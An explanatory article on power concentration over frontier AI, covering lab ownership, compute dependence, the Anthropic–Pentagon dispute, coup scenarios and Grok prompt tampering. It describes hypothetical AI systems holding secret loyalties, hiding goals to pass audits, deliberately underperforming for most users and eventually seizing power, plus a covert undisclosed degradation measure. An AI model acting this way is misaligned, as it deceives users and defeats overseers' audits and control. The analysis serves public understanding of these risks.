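# Does control of frontier AI by a small group create risks of abuse or instability?

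## What does it mean for a small group to control frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time, including unreleased ones. In late 2026 these are large language models, which work with text, images and computer code and can carry out long tasks on their own. Three companies make the strongest ones: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Inside each company a small group, from one person to a few dozen, can decide how to train the system, what it must refuse and who may use it. Governments can sometimes overrule the companies.

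Some writers on AI policy think control of frontier AI by a small group is dangerous whoever is in the group. They worry about abuse and instability among the people who keep control, whereas an older worry in the field is that AI systems might escape human control. Abuse means that people use their control for their own ends, against the law, their mandate or the interests of others. Instability means that events inside the group, such as a feud, a sacking or an illness, suddenly or erratically change who controls a system or what they use it for.

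Both came up in court in 2026, when Elon Musk lost a lawsuit accusing OpenAI, which he co-founded, of betraying its charitable purpose. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* that AI's future still depends on "a remarkably small group of powerful tech figures and their personal rivalries."

### What there is to control

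A frontier system has several parts, and different people hold them.

Control of frontier AI starts with chips, because nobody can train or run a large model without data centres full of them. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, reports that Nvidia's products made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI computing capacity. Most labs therefore depend on somebody else's hardware. Anthropic has $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). One of its suppliers, SpaceX, is also a direct competitor because it owns the AI lab xAI. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion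 a month for computing, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Such a supplier cannot rewrite Anthropic's model, Claude, but it could in principle decline to renew the contract.

The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The company legally owns them, but they are stored as files on servers, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model, with or without the maker's restrictions. Engineers and security staff who can reach those servers therefore have a kind of control that the organisation chart doesn't show. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, run and modify (open weights), and they can't recall those copies later.

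The people who control a frontier model also decide which data and rewards shape it in training, and whose instructions it learns to put first. A chief executive and senior researchers set the aims, and a few engineers carry them out. An engineer with the right permissions might also alter a model without an order from above. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, discusses the possibility of secret loyalties, meaning concealed dispositions in an AI system to serve one person or group.

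A model's rules are easier to change than its training. Companies enforce many of them with classifiers, separate programs that monitor conversations and block or redirect certain requests. Staff can tighten or loosen these without telling anyone. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it included a covert measure that made the model less useful to people who seemed to be building a competing frontier AI, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. Other restrictions visibly switched users to an older model, but this one gave no notice, so a rival's engineers could have blamed their own prompts for the weakened model's results.

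Lastly, a small group can control who uses a model before its public release. Anthropic gave a preview of its Mythos model to about 150 organisations from April 2026, and by June they had reported more than 10,000 critical security flaws in their own systems, according to Jacobs in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted*. Anthropic chose the organisations in consultation with the US government. Those two months of early access helped them defend their systems, but would have been just as valuable to an attacker who had been given the same access. A company's own staff can use a model even earlier.

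The people who do this work answer to people who can replace them. A board can usually dismiss a chief executive, a controlling shareholder can often replace a board, and a state can give orders to all of them.

### Who holds control in late 2026

No lab is far ahead. In the essay *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026), a researcher who forecasts AI progress, judges that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. The results Anthropic published with its November model are consistent with this. *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Anthropic's model scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, compared with 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On a test of business workflows, Google's model leads with 53.9%, compared with 51.4% for Anthropic's. xAI and Meta also train large models.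 The best open-weight models, mostly Chinese, trail the leaders by some months.

So there are several small groups, one for each lab, and they compete. Within each company the question is who has the votes.

SpaceX is the clearest case. It absorbed xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. The company told investors in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Musk would hold about 82% of the votes after the sale. Most of his votes come from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while the public's Class A shares carry one. Class B holders also elect a majority of the board, and only their vote can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. Fortune (2026) reported that overseers of investment funds objected to the plan and pointed out that Musk therefore can't be removed unless he votes for it.

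Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing required before a US stock listing and dated 26 October, sets out five classes of common stock. The public can buy only one of them, as Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. It belongs to a company whose members are seven co-founders with one vote each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The majority decides how to cast the whole block, so any four of the seven can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. Each founder also owns ordinary shares that will carry about 1.6% of the total vote after the listing, according to Financial Express. If all seven vote the same way, they will have roughly 61% of the vote.

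A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of Anthropic's directors. This is a partial check on the founders, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The founders' power can also expire. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three founders remain in the founders' company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the special share ceases to exist. Control of one of the world's leading AI developers could therefore pass to different people because five founders resigned, fell out or died.

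Google and Meta follow the older Silicon Valley pattern of founder control. Mark Zuckerberg has super-voting shares at Meta (The Next Web, *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*), which gave him about three-fifths of the votes in 2025. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had slightly more than half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent. At OpenAI, by contrast, no founder has had a majority since the company's restructuring in October 2025, and a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the company that builds the models.

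Voting power is the best-documented part of control over frontier AI, but it is easy to overstate its importance. It determines who can remove whom. Page and Brin do not manage Google from day to day, and a shareholder with 82% of the votes still needs engineers who will do what he asks. In an ordinary week, the chief executive and a few research leaders have far more influence than any shareholder over what a model learns.

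### Access is not control

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that they are the same underlying model. Fable is on general sale to individual subscribers and companies. Mythos is mainly for cybersecurity or biomedical research organisations whose applications Anthropic has approved.

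Fable and Mythos differ in their classifiers. If a Fable user asks for something like a working exploit for a software flaw, a classifier sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Most biology research questions go to another older model, Opus 5. Mythos users get the full system for the work Anthropic has cleared them to do. This extra access is useful. In a company test on 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic also changes what the classifiers block. Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than the previous version. Users had complained that the earlier filters were too broad, but they could not change the filters themselves.

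Control of an AI system is the ability to set the terms on which it is used, which includes retraining the model, changing its rules and switching it off, while access is the ability to use the system on terms somebody else sets. A hospital laboratory with Mythos has better access than a Fable subscriber but no more control. More than a billion people now use AI chatbots, and the number who could change how any frontier model behaves is tiny by comparison.

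Events in the summer of 2026 illustrated the difference. Anthropic introduced the two-level arrangement on 9 June (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Three days later, it received a US export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, inside or outside the country. The company concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer, and did so. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and refers to a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people." A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Customers began to regain access to Fable on 1 July, according to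 *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

In that episode, a company and a government department had control, and the department had more of it. Anthropic objected to the lack of a fair and transparent process, but said in the same statement that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments. The customers lost a tool overnight and had no part in the decision.

The distinction between access and control also matters for remedies, because a measure can change one without changing the other. Cotra's first proposal would require AI companies to sell any model they use internally. That would spread access, but the seller could still retrain the model or quietly give some customers a worse one. Her second would require companies to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training them to do otherwise. That would limit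 control without giving anyone else access. Both proposals would need an outside party to check compliance. Open weights spread control as well as access, since everyone who downloads a copy controls that copy.

### The argument in steps

People who fear concentrated control seldom set their case out in full. Put together, it runs like this:

1. A few people control each frontier AI system.
2. Members of any such group may abuse that control, quarrel, become impaired or come to want different things.
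3. Powerful AI enlarges the damage when this happens, and weakens the outside checks that would normally contain it.
4. So control of frontier AI, or access to it, should be spread more widely.

The second step groups abuse with instability, but a reform that makes a group harder to capture may also make it more likely to break up. Nobody at SpaceX can outvote Musk, so a boardroom split there is unlikely to change who is in charge, but everything depends on his intentions and state of mind. At Anthropic, a single founder who wanted to misuse the company's voting power would need three others to agree, which is some protection against abuse. But a group that decides by four votes to three can also have factions, and one member's change of mind can reverse its decisions.

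The evidence for the first step is mostly public: share registers, chip sales and benchmark results. The step is well supported, though there are several groups, and each depends on suppliers and on a state. The case for it would be weaker if open-weight models caught up with the frontier or many more companies reached it.

The second step is almost impossible to deny as worded, because any group of people *may* quarrel. To show how serious the risk is, the argument needs to establish how often insiders have misused these systems, how often founders have split, and how often a leader's judgement has failed with nobody able to step in. Those rates have to come from the history of ruling groups and the short record of the labs themselves. It would also help to know whether AI labs do worse than other large companies, which survive a good deal of feuding.

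The third step gives the argument most of its force but has the least evidence, because it is largely about systems that do not exist yet. Large undertakings have always needed many people, who had to be persuaded, or at least not driven to refuse. 80,000 Hours cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs 1.5 million to operate. A leader with a sufficiently capable AI workforce could do without most of those workers. Stead and Hobbs make the same point about the top of an organisation. Heads of state have had to rely on generals and senior officials who could turn against them, and company leaders have had to rely on boards and executives. Loyal AI systems could make such allies unnecessary. In the extreme case, the worry is that AI could enable a coup.

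Cotra adds that a lead of a few months matters little while progress is gradual. But if AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply, the same lead could leave one company with systems vastly stronger than anyone else's. Police forces and armies would then have to rely on the company's own systems to defend against them.

None of this is certain, as 80,000 Hours concedes. The acceleration might fade, letting trailing companies catch up. Cheaper ways to reach high performance could bring more companies to the frontier, and strong competition could keep good models available to the public. The June shutdown suggests that outside checks have not already failed, since one letter was enough to take a leading lab's best models off the market. But it is weaker evidence that power is well distributed, because the check worked through a few officials who could act without giving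 reasons in public.

The fourth step does not follow from the other three. Even if those three are true, spreading control could make matters worse, because more holders means more people who could each do serious harm alone. Cotra sees this difficulty in keeping several companies level with one another, because a tighter race leaves each of them less time to make its systems safe. Supporting the fourth step requires comparing the harm to expect from a few holders with the harm to expect from many, so evidence about the few is not enough.

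Wider access to frontier AI does not change who controls it, since the same people can still retrain the model or withdraw it. The case for wider access has to be that people with good AI of their own are harder to harm or better able to notice abuse. The Mythos preview gives some support to the first claim, because its users found many flaws in their own systems. But they relied on access that Anthropic could have withdrawn.

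## How could a small group use AI to take power?

Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to help. Dean Ball argues in *These Parchment Barriers*, the September 2026 essay that launched OpenAI's AI Futures blog, that modern states grew out of this dependence. Governments needed people to fight for them and people to tax, so they had to bargain with both. Ball, who leads a team at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity, fears that machines could soon do the fighting and data centres provide the revenue, which would leave most people with little to bargain with.

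Soldiers who seize power may still be unable to govern without the cooperation of the rest of society. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, mentions a coup in Ghana that left so many parts of society dissatisfied that the military eventually handed power back to a more democratic government.

Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, Davidson explains that troops don't want to fight their own colleagues, so during a coup attempt most of them side with whoever they expect to win. A small faction can therefore succeed if everyone else believes it has already won. In established democracies, each soldier expects the others to stay loyal to the constitution. This protects the government, and military coups there are very rare. A more realistic danger is that elected leaders dismantle the limits on their own power,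 as happened in Venezuela. But these leaders also need a broad coalition of supporters and have to justify their actions to it.

AI would change this if it could do the helpers' work. Rose Hadshar, also of Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that people's labour gives them bargaining power that nobody can confiscate. At present, even a billionaire who wants a lot of work done has to find people with the right skills who are willing to do it, and organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size. With enough computers, the billionaire could run more copies of an AI system instead. Hadshar accepts that she is predicting a far more extreme concentration of power than any in the past. If AI never advanced beyond the systems available when she spoke, she would expect only the moderate concentration that already exists.

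Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden, describes three developments that would make it easier for a few people to seize a country: AI that openly obeys one leader, AI that secretly obeys somebody, and very powerful AI that only a few people can use. All three require systems much better than those available when the report came out, able to beat the best human experts at work such as strategy, hacking and weapons design. The report estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of such a system.

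Some forecasters now expect such systems much sooner. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks there is a 1 in 3 chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Christiano mainly worries about AI systems taking power for themselves, but a system capable of that could also take power for a person it obeyed.

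### Singular loyalty

An AI system has a singular loyalty if it obeys one person or small group above the law and the rules of the institution it works in. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. A president wants staff who carry out the president's policies, a chief executive wants engineers who don't argue, and both have the formal authority to ask for them.

It is also hard to write down what a good soldier or official would do. Forethought gives the example of military robots whose designers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. Most of the time the law and the orders agree, so nobody notices the ambiguity. In a constitutional crisis, the robots might carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. Davidson told AXRP that under current US law it might be legal to program such robots to follow only the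 president's instructions.

The argument assumes more technical progress for replacing soldiers than for replacing officials. Engineers would have to build machines that can do everything soldiers do, and an army would have to buy many of them. It would not need enough to replace every soldier, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. Officials' work needs only software, so AI could replace them sooner. The effects would be less dramatic but still serious. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff, and with cheap AI labour a leader could investigate every critic for minor offences. An electoral commission staffed by AI systems that obey the leader would no longer be much of a check on the leader's power.

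The main obstacle is that this would happen in the open. Legislatures vote on military budgets, armed forces test what they buy, and the soldiers and officials being replaced are still in their jobs during the transition. Forethought concedes that AI systems won't be slavishly loyal by default and that there will be pressure to make them follow the law. It expects scrutiny to weaken in a war or another emergency, when a delay can look more dangerous than a badly tested weapon. That is plausible, but it makes singular loyalty mostly a political risk, because a leader would have to win a public argument about whom the machines should obey while still relying on people.

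### Secret loyalty

A secret loyalty would avoid that public argument, because the system would appear to serve its users or the state. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company, because models increasingly help build their successors. An executive could order the company's AI workforce to make the next model secretly loyal, and that model could pass the loyalty on to the one after it. Several generations later, the armed forces might buy weapons designed by a compromised system. Their inspectors would have to find a flaw introduced long before the purchase, and the systems carrying it might try hard to pass the tests.

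This depends on AI doing nearly all the work of AI research, so that few or no employees are in a position to notice. It also depends on a loyalty subtle enough to survive an audit. Neither condition held in April 2025. As a proof of concept, researchers had already trained models that hid their goals until they could act on them, but the report described this kind of deception as basic and easy to discover. Putting a hidden loyalty into a prominent commercial model would have taken so much technical work that somebody would probably have noticed.

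Detection methods may improve as fast as concealment methods, but Forethought is concerned that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, or may lack access to the training data and the model's internals. A government can partly protect itself by buying from several companies, since a loyalty hidden in one company's systems would not give anyone control of the others. This works only while several companies make systems good enough to buy.

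Plotters would also have to trust the AI they use. Transformer's March 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved* argues that some of the biggest problems in making AI do what people intend are far from solved. An executive who orders a model to hide one loyalty therefore can't be sure that it isn't hiding another. This might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead anyway. Forethought considers a case in which such a coup succeeds at first, but the AI systems later take power for themselves.

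### Exclusive access

AI that is secretly or openly loyal to a small group is most dangerous where armies and governments already use AI widely. Exclusive access to very capable AI could be dangerous even where they don't. If everybody had the same systems, people could use them to keep each other in check. But a small group with much better AI than anyone else could out-plan its opponents, find loopholes in constitutional safeguards, hack into computers or develop new weapons.

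Forethought expects fewer companies to be able to stay at the frontier as costs rise, and fewer people inside those companies to have access to the strongest models. It cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Governments may also merge projects for security. Inside a company, managers are likely to keep the most dangerous capabilities from the public and most employees, which is a sensible precaution against misuse. But a chief executive may be able to demand an exemption by citing productivity, and a head of state can cite national security. Once AI does the research, most of the human researchers who now use the strongest models will no longer need them.

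Outsiders might not know how strong those models were. When the report came out, no rule required companies to disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally.

All this matters much less if the gap between the best AI systems and the rest is small or closes quickly. Rival labs are therefore the strongest obstacle, and in late 2026 several still have systems of similar capability. Weapons also have to be manufactured after they are designed. Private armies have been impossible to hide because building one takes many people and a long time. Forethought answers that AI could automate the factories too, but that would require large numbers of very capable robots, in addition to everything else the argument assumes. A few people with exclusive access would probably find it easier to gain power through politics than by arming themselves.

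The three dangers can also reinforce each other. Openly obedient AI engineers would be well suited to planting a secret loyalty, because they would not report the order. A secretly loyal model could deliberately do worse work for everyone except the person it serves. That person would then have exclusive access, in practice, to the model's full abilities, even if millions of people used the same product.

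Power could also become concentrated without a coup. Hadshar described one such scenario to 80,000 Hours. The United States still holds elections, but biased AI systems from large technology companies help the parties choose their candidates. Nobody has a job, so voters support whoever offers the most generous state benefits. A handful of people decide foreign policy and investment. Every step might be legal, so there would be no single moment when a court or an army had to take sides.

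Something similar has happened in oil-rich countries, where governments can live off oil revenue instead of taxing citizens and often become less accountable as a result. Forethought thinks taxes on AI companies could have the same effect. Voters in Hadshar's scenario could still elect somebody who promised to break up the companies, so the scenario requires that they either don't understand what is happening or don't much mind. She thinks there is a real possibility that they won't understand, because change may be too fast to follow and powerful people may deliberately confuse the public.

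### Could a company overpower a state?

Cotra starts from the premise that people will need AI to defend themselves against AI. Software developers already use it to find and repair flaws before an attacker's AI can exploit them. She expects that people will also come to need it against fraud, propaganda and eventually armed drones. Customers can use one company's AI to guard against another's while several companies have equally good systems, but they lose that option if one company's AI becomes much better than the rest.

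The company could then sell its AI to the government, or keep it. She writes that selling a model that was actually loyal to the chief executive would be like having foreign double agents run the whole government. If the company kept the model, it could use an enormous AI workforce to develop weapons that might threaten the US military. She calls this plausible, and says it depends on how suddenly AI improves once it can do AI research.

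The more automation speeds up AI research, the more a short lead matters. Suppose a company automates its research three months before its nearest rival and then progresses ten times as fast. By the time the rival automates its own research, the leader has made 30 months of progress at the old pace. If automation only doubles the pace, the leader has made six months of progress. The tenfold speedup is hypothetical, but some insiders do expect a three-month lead. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked an audience of about 100 people, some 40% of whom worked at frontier labs, how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its research. The typical answer was about three months, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026). The audience thought the company would give up only about a third of that lead to make its systems safer. A show of hands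 is weak evidence about the future, but this one suggests that people in the industry don't expect the leader to wait for the others.

In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research, so the condition Cotra describes may be met soon. Even then, a company would have only a few months to turn better software into lasting power, unless it could extend its lead. Forethought suggests it might do so by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors, or sabotaging those competitors. The first two are ordinary business tactics, so a government might not treat them as a warning.

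### How likely is it?

The pseudonymous author nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century and that somebody solves the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people in control of it intend.

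Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve presidents, prime ministers or dictators. The two largest are an autocracy getting ahead of the democracies in AI and a democratic leader allying with one of the top AI companies. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. The author rates these lower mainly because the company's own government could notice the company gaining power and step in.

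These numbers are mostly judgement. The author gives wide ranges and explains that the estimates mix gut feeling with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings. Such a model can make a person's guesses consistent, but it can't test whether they are right. Small differences in the inputs can also have large effects. If a takeover requires four steps in sequence, a forecaster who gives each step a 60% chance gets an overall probability of 13%, while one who gives each step 80% gets 41%. Nobody has a track record of predicting this kind of event, so it would be hard to say which forecaster was unreasonable.

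For a reader who thinks there is only an even chance that both conditions will hold, this source adds about 11 or 12 percentage points of risk. If alignment fails, the greater danger may be that nobody controls the AI.

The ranking of the routes depends on the argument that governments can and will stop a company. Readers can check that argument, so the ranking is more useful than the percentages.

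### Would governments stop a company?

The objection has considerable historical support. In his August 2026 essay *Locked Down*, Leicht points out that states have repeatedly taken control of powerful technologies, including missiles and supercomputers, to protect their monopoly on violence. He expects the US government to do the same with frontier AI. Linch, a reader who replied to Cotra's essay, similarly thought partial or full nationalisation of the AI companies much more likely than a company overpowering the state. He thought the executive branch would then decide which goals the models should have.

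But states can be slow to rein in a powerful company. The British East India Company won the right to tax Bengal in 1765, and raised taxes during a famine that killed at least a million people. It had its own army of about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's, who swore loyalty to the company. Gautam Mukunda recounts this history in a Bloomberg column, published in Bulgarian by Investor.bg as *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*. Parliament had reason not to intervene, since in the 1770s almost a quarter of the members of the House of Commons held the company's shares or took its money. Britain nationalised the company only after the Indian rebellion of 1857.

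The comparison is limited because the East India Company never threatened London, and the people it harmed had no votes there. A US government would presumably move faster against a company that threatened Washington. Still, the case shows that a state may tolerate a dangerous company for decades while its politicians profit from it. AI companies have begun to spend heavily on politics. According to Mukunda, AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on one congressional primary in New York, although different companies and executives backed different candidates.

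The export-control order that took Anthropic's best models offline in June 2026 shows that the US government can act quickly, but the order worked because the company obeyed. An executive who was planning to seize power might shut down the public service and keep using the model inside the company, where officials would have more trouble seeing it. The government is therefore a strong check while AI improves gradually and officials understand what the labs have. It is a weaker check if a company can hide a sudden jump in capability, or if the police and the army can no longer work without that company's systems, and it is no check if it doesn't want to stop the company.

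### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the clearest example so far of a state and an AI company restraining each other. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* says that by early 2026 the US military was already using Claude in classified systems, reportedly including in the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and in February it rejected a demand from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to drop those limits. Both limits bear on the fear that AI could let a ruler govern without human helpers, since autonomous weapons could replace soldiers and automated surveillance could replace a large secret police.

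On 3 March Hegseth used two laws to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred its products from the supply chain for Pentagon contracts. Officials normally reserve that label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained that month of being "dependent on this one provider who wants to insert their policy preferences" into operations (quoted in Reason, *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*, 2026).

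Michael has a point that nobody elected Anthropic's managers and that an officer who relies on a model in combat needs to know when it might refuse. But soldiers can refuse illegal orders, and automation threatens to remove that protection. A machine that never refused would have the singular loyalty that Forethought warns about. Michael also says that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development in general, whereas the company publicly defends two much narrower exceptions.

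Anthropic sued. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation 2–1.

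The two courts could rule differently because they applied different laws. The statute in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a national security system, while the statute in the Washington case refers to "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The Washington appeals court therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. It cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would breach its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the "any person" statute also required malice.

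The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The fear of secret loyalties similarly rests on the idea that whoever trains a model keeps some influence over the people who depend on it, although nothing about Anthropic's restrictions was secret.

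Anthropic limited what the state could do with its model by keeping its restrictions, and Michael said in November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". The company claims to have lost billions of dollars in business. But it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, so it could evidently afford to refuse, whereas a smaller supplier might have given in.

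The restraint was also slow and incomplete. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker. If one lab refuses a request, the Pentagon can still ask another.

The appeals ruling makes it riskier for any supplier to refuse government demands. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government may now be able to use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions interfere with its operations. In 2025 Forethought recommended contract terms as one protection against coups, partly because a government can't change them on its own. It still can't, but it can shut out a supplier that insists on such terms and buy from one that doesn't. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for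 refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

### If the company and the state combine

Anthropic and the Pentagon could check each other because they wanted different things. If a head of government and a chief executive wanted the same thing, the company could supply AI that obeyed the leader, and the leader could supply contracts, legal protection and the use of the police and the army. The objection that governments would stop a company does not apply here, because the government would be its partner. It therefore makes sense that nonplus ranks such an alliance as one of the two largest risks in the forecast.

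There is no public evidence that anybody is planning this, but there are signs that the US government and AI executives have close relations that outsiders can do little to supervise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority can receive reports or impose penalties. The same month, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as quoted in the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That guardrail would not protect against a president who used obedient AI to take power.

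Elon Musk, who controls the AI lab xAI through SpaceX, also helps lead Project Meridian, an advisory group that Pete Hegseth set up in September to recommend future military technology. Three watchdog organisations have sued, arguing that the group breaks transparency rules. In November a federal judge, Amy Berman Jackson, called its work "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The group can only advise, and the lawsuit is unresolved. The order shows that a court can still protect the records of such a partnership, at least once someone knows enough to sue.

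An alliance between a president and one lab would still have to contend with the other labs, the courts, Congress and its own employees. The rival labs would matter most if they could offer comparable AI to the people resisting. A government could eliminate these rivals by merging frontier AI development into a single national project, which is why Forethought advises against centralisation unless necessary to reduce other risks.

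*Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* (Fortunato, 2026) describes the American arrangement as "mutual capture", in which the state depends on a few firms that answer to shareholders. In Fortunato's account, China has abolished the tension between public and private power. A Chinese company would be much less able to refuse its government what Anthropic refused the Pentagon. An autocrat whose country took the lead in AI would already be in power and so would not need to stage a coup, but he would still need human helpers until AI could replace them.

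## Have owners and insiders already misused AI systems?

As far as anyone knows, nobody has yet used AI to seize a state. Owners and employees have misused AI systems in smaller ways, and the best-documented cases concern Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. Grok posts many of its answers publicly on Musk's social network, X, where thousands of people can notice changes. This makes misuse easier to spot than at other labs, so the number of known cases doesn't prove that xAI's staff behave worse.

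### The unauthorised changes to Grok

A chatbot processes written instructions from its maker, called the system prompt, before it processes a user's question. Changing the system prompt is quick and needs no retraining. At about 3:15 a.m. California time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed Grok's system prompt. Grok then began answering unrelated questions with commentary on "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject on which Musk often posts. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent it a photo from a dog show with the words "is this true?" and got a reply about attacks on white farmers, according to Newsday (2025).

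xAI gave its explanation nearly two days later. It confirmed that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy, and that whoever made the change had got around the normal code review. The company did not say who that was, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* pointed out. So the change and the missing approval are well established, because xAI admitted both, but the culprit and the motive are not. Musk was posting about the same subject that week, which made people suspicious, but there is no public evidence that he ordered the change.

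In a similar incident in February, users had found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved and that the company reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. He blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and made the change without asking anyone for confirmation.

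If xAI's account is right, one employee could change what a chatbot told millions of people without a colleague's approval. But neither change lasted long. Golbeck thought that whoever made the May change had made a mistake that caused the answer to appear far more often than intended. If the answer had appeared only when people asked about South Africa, the change might have lasted much longer.

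After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. These are sensible precautions against a rogue employee, but they would not stop an owner who can approve changes himself.

### Grok and its owner's opinions

In July 2025 users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's views before giving its own. In *Grok*, the software developer Willison (2025) describes asking it to say in one word whether it supported Israel or Palestine. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict and answered "Israel". The search was visible in the model's reasoning, so other people could try the same test. The result varied, and another user reported that Grok had looked for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

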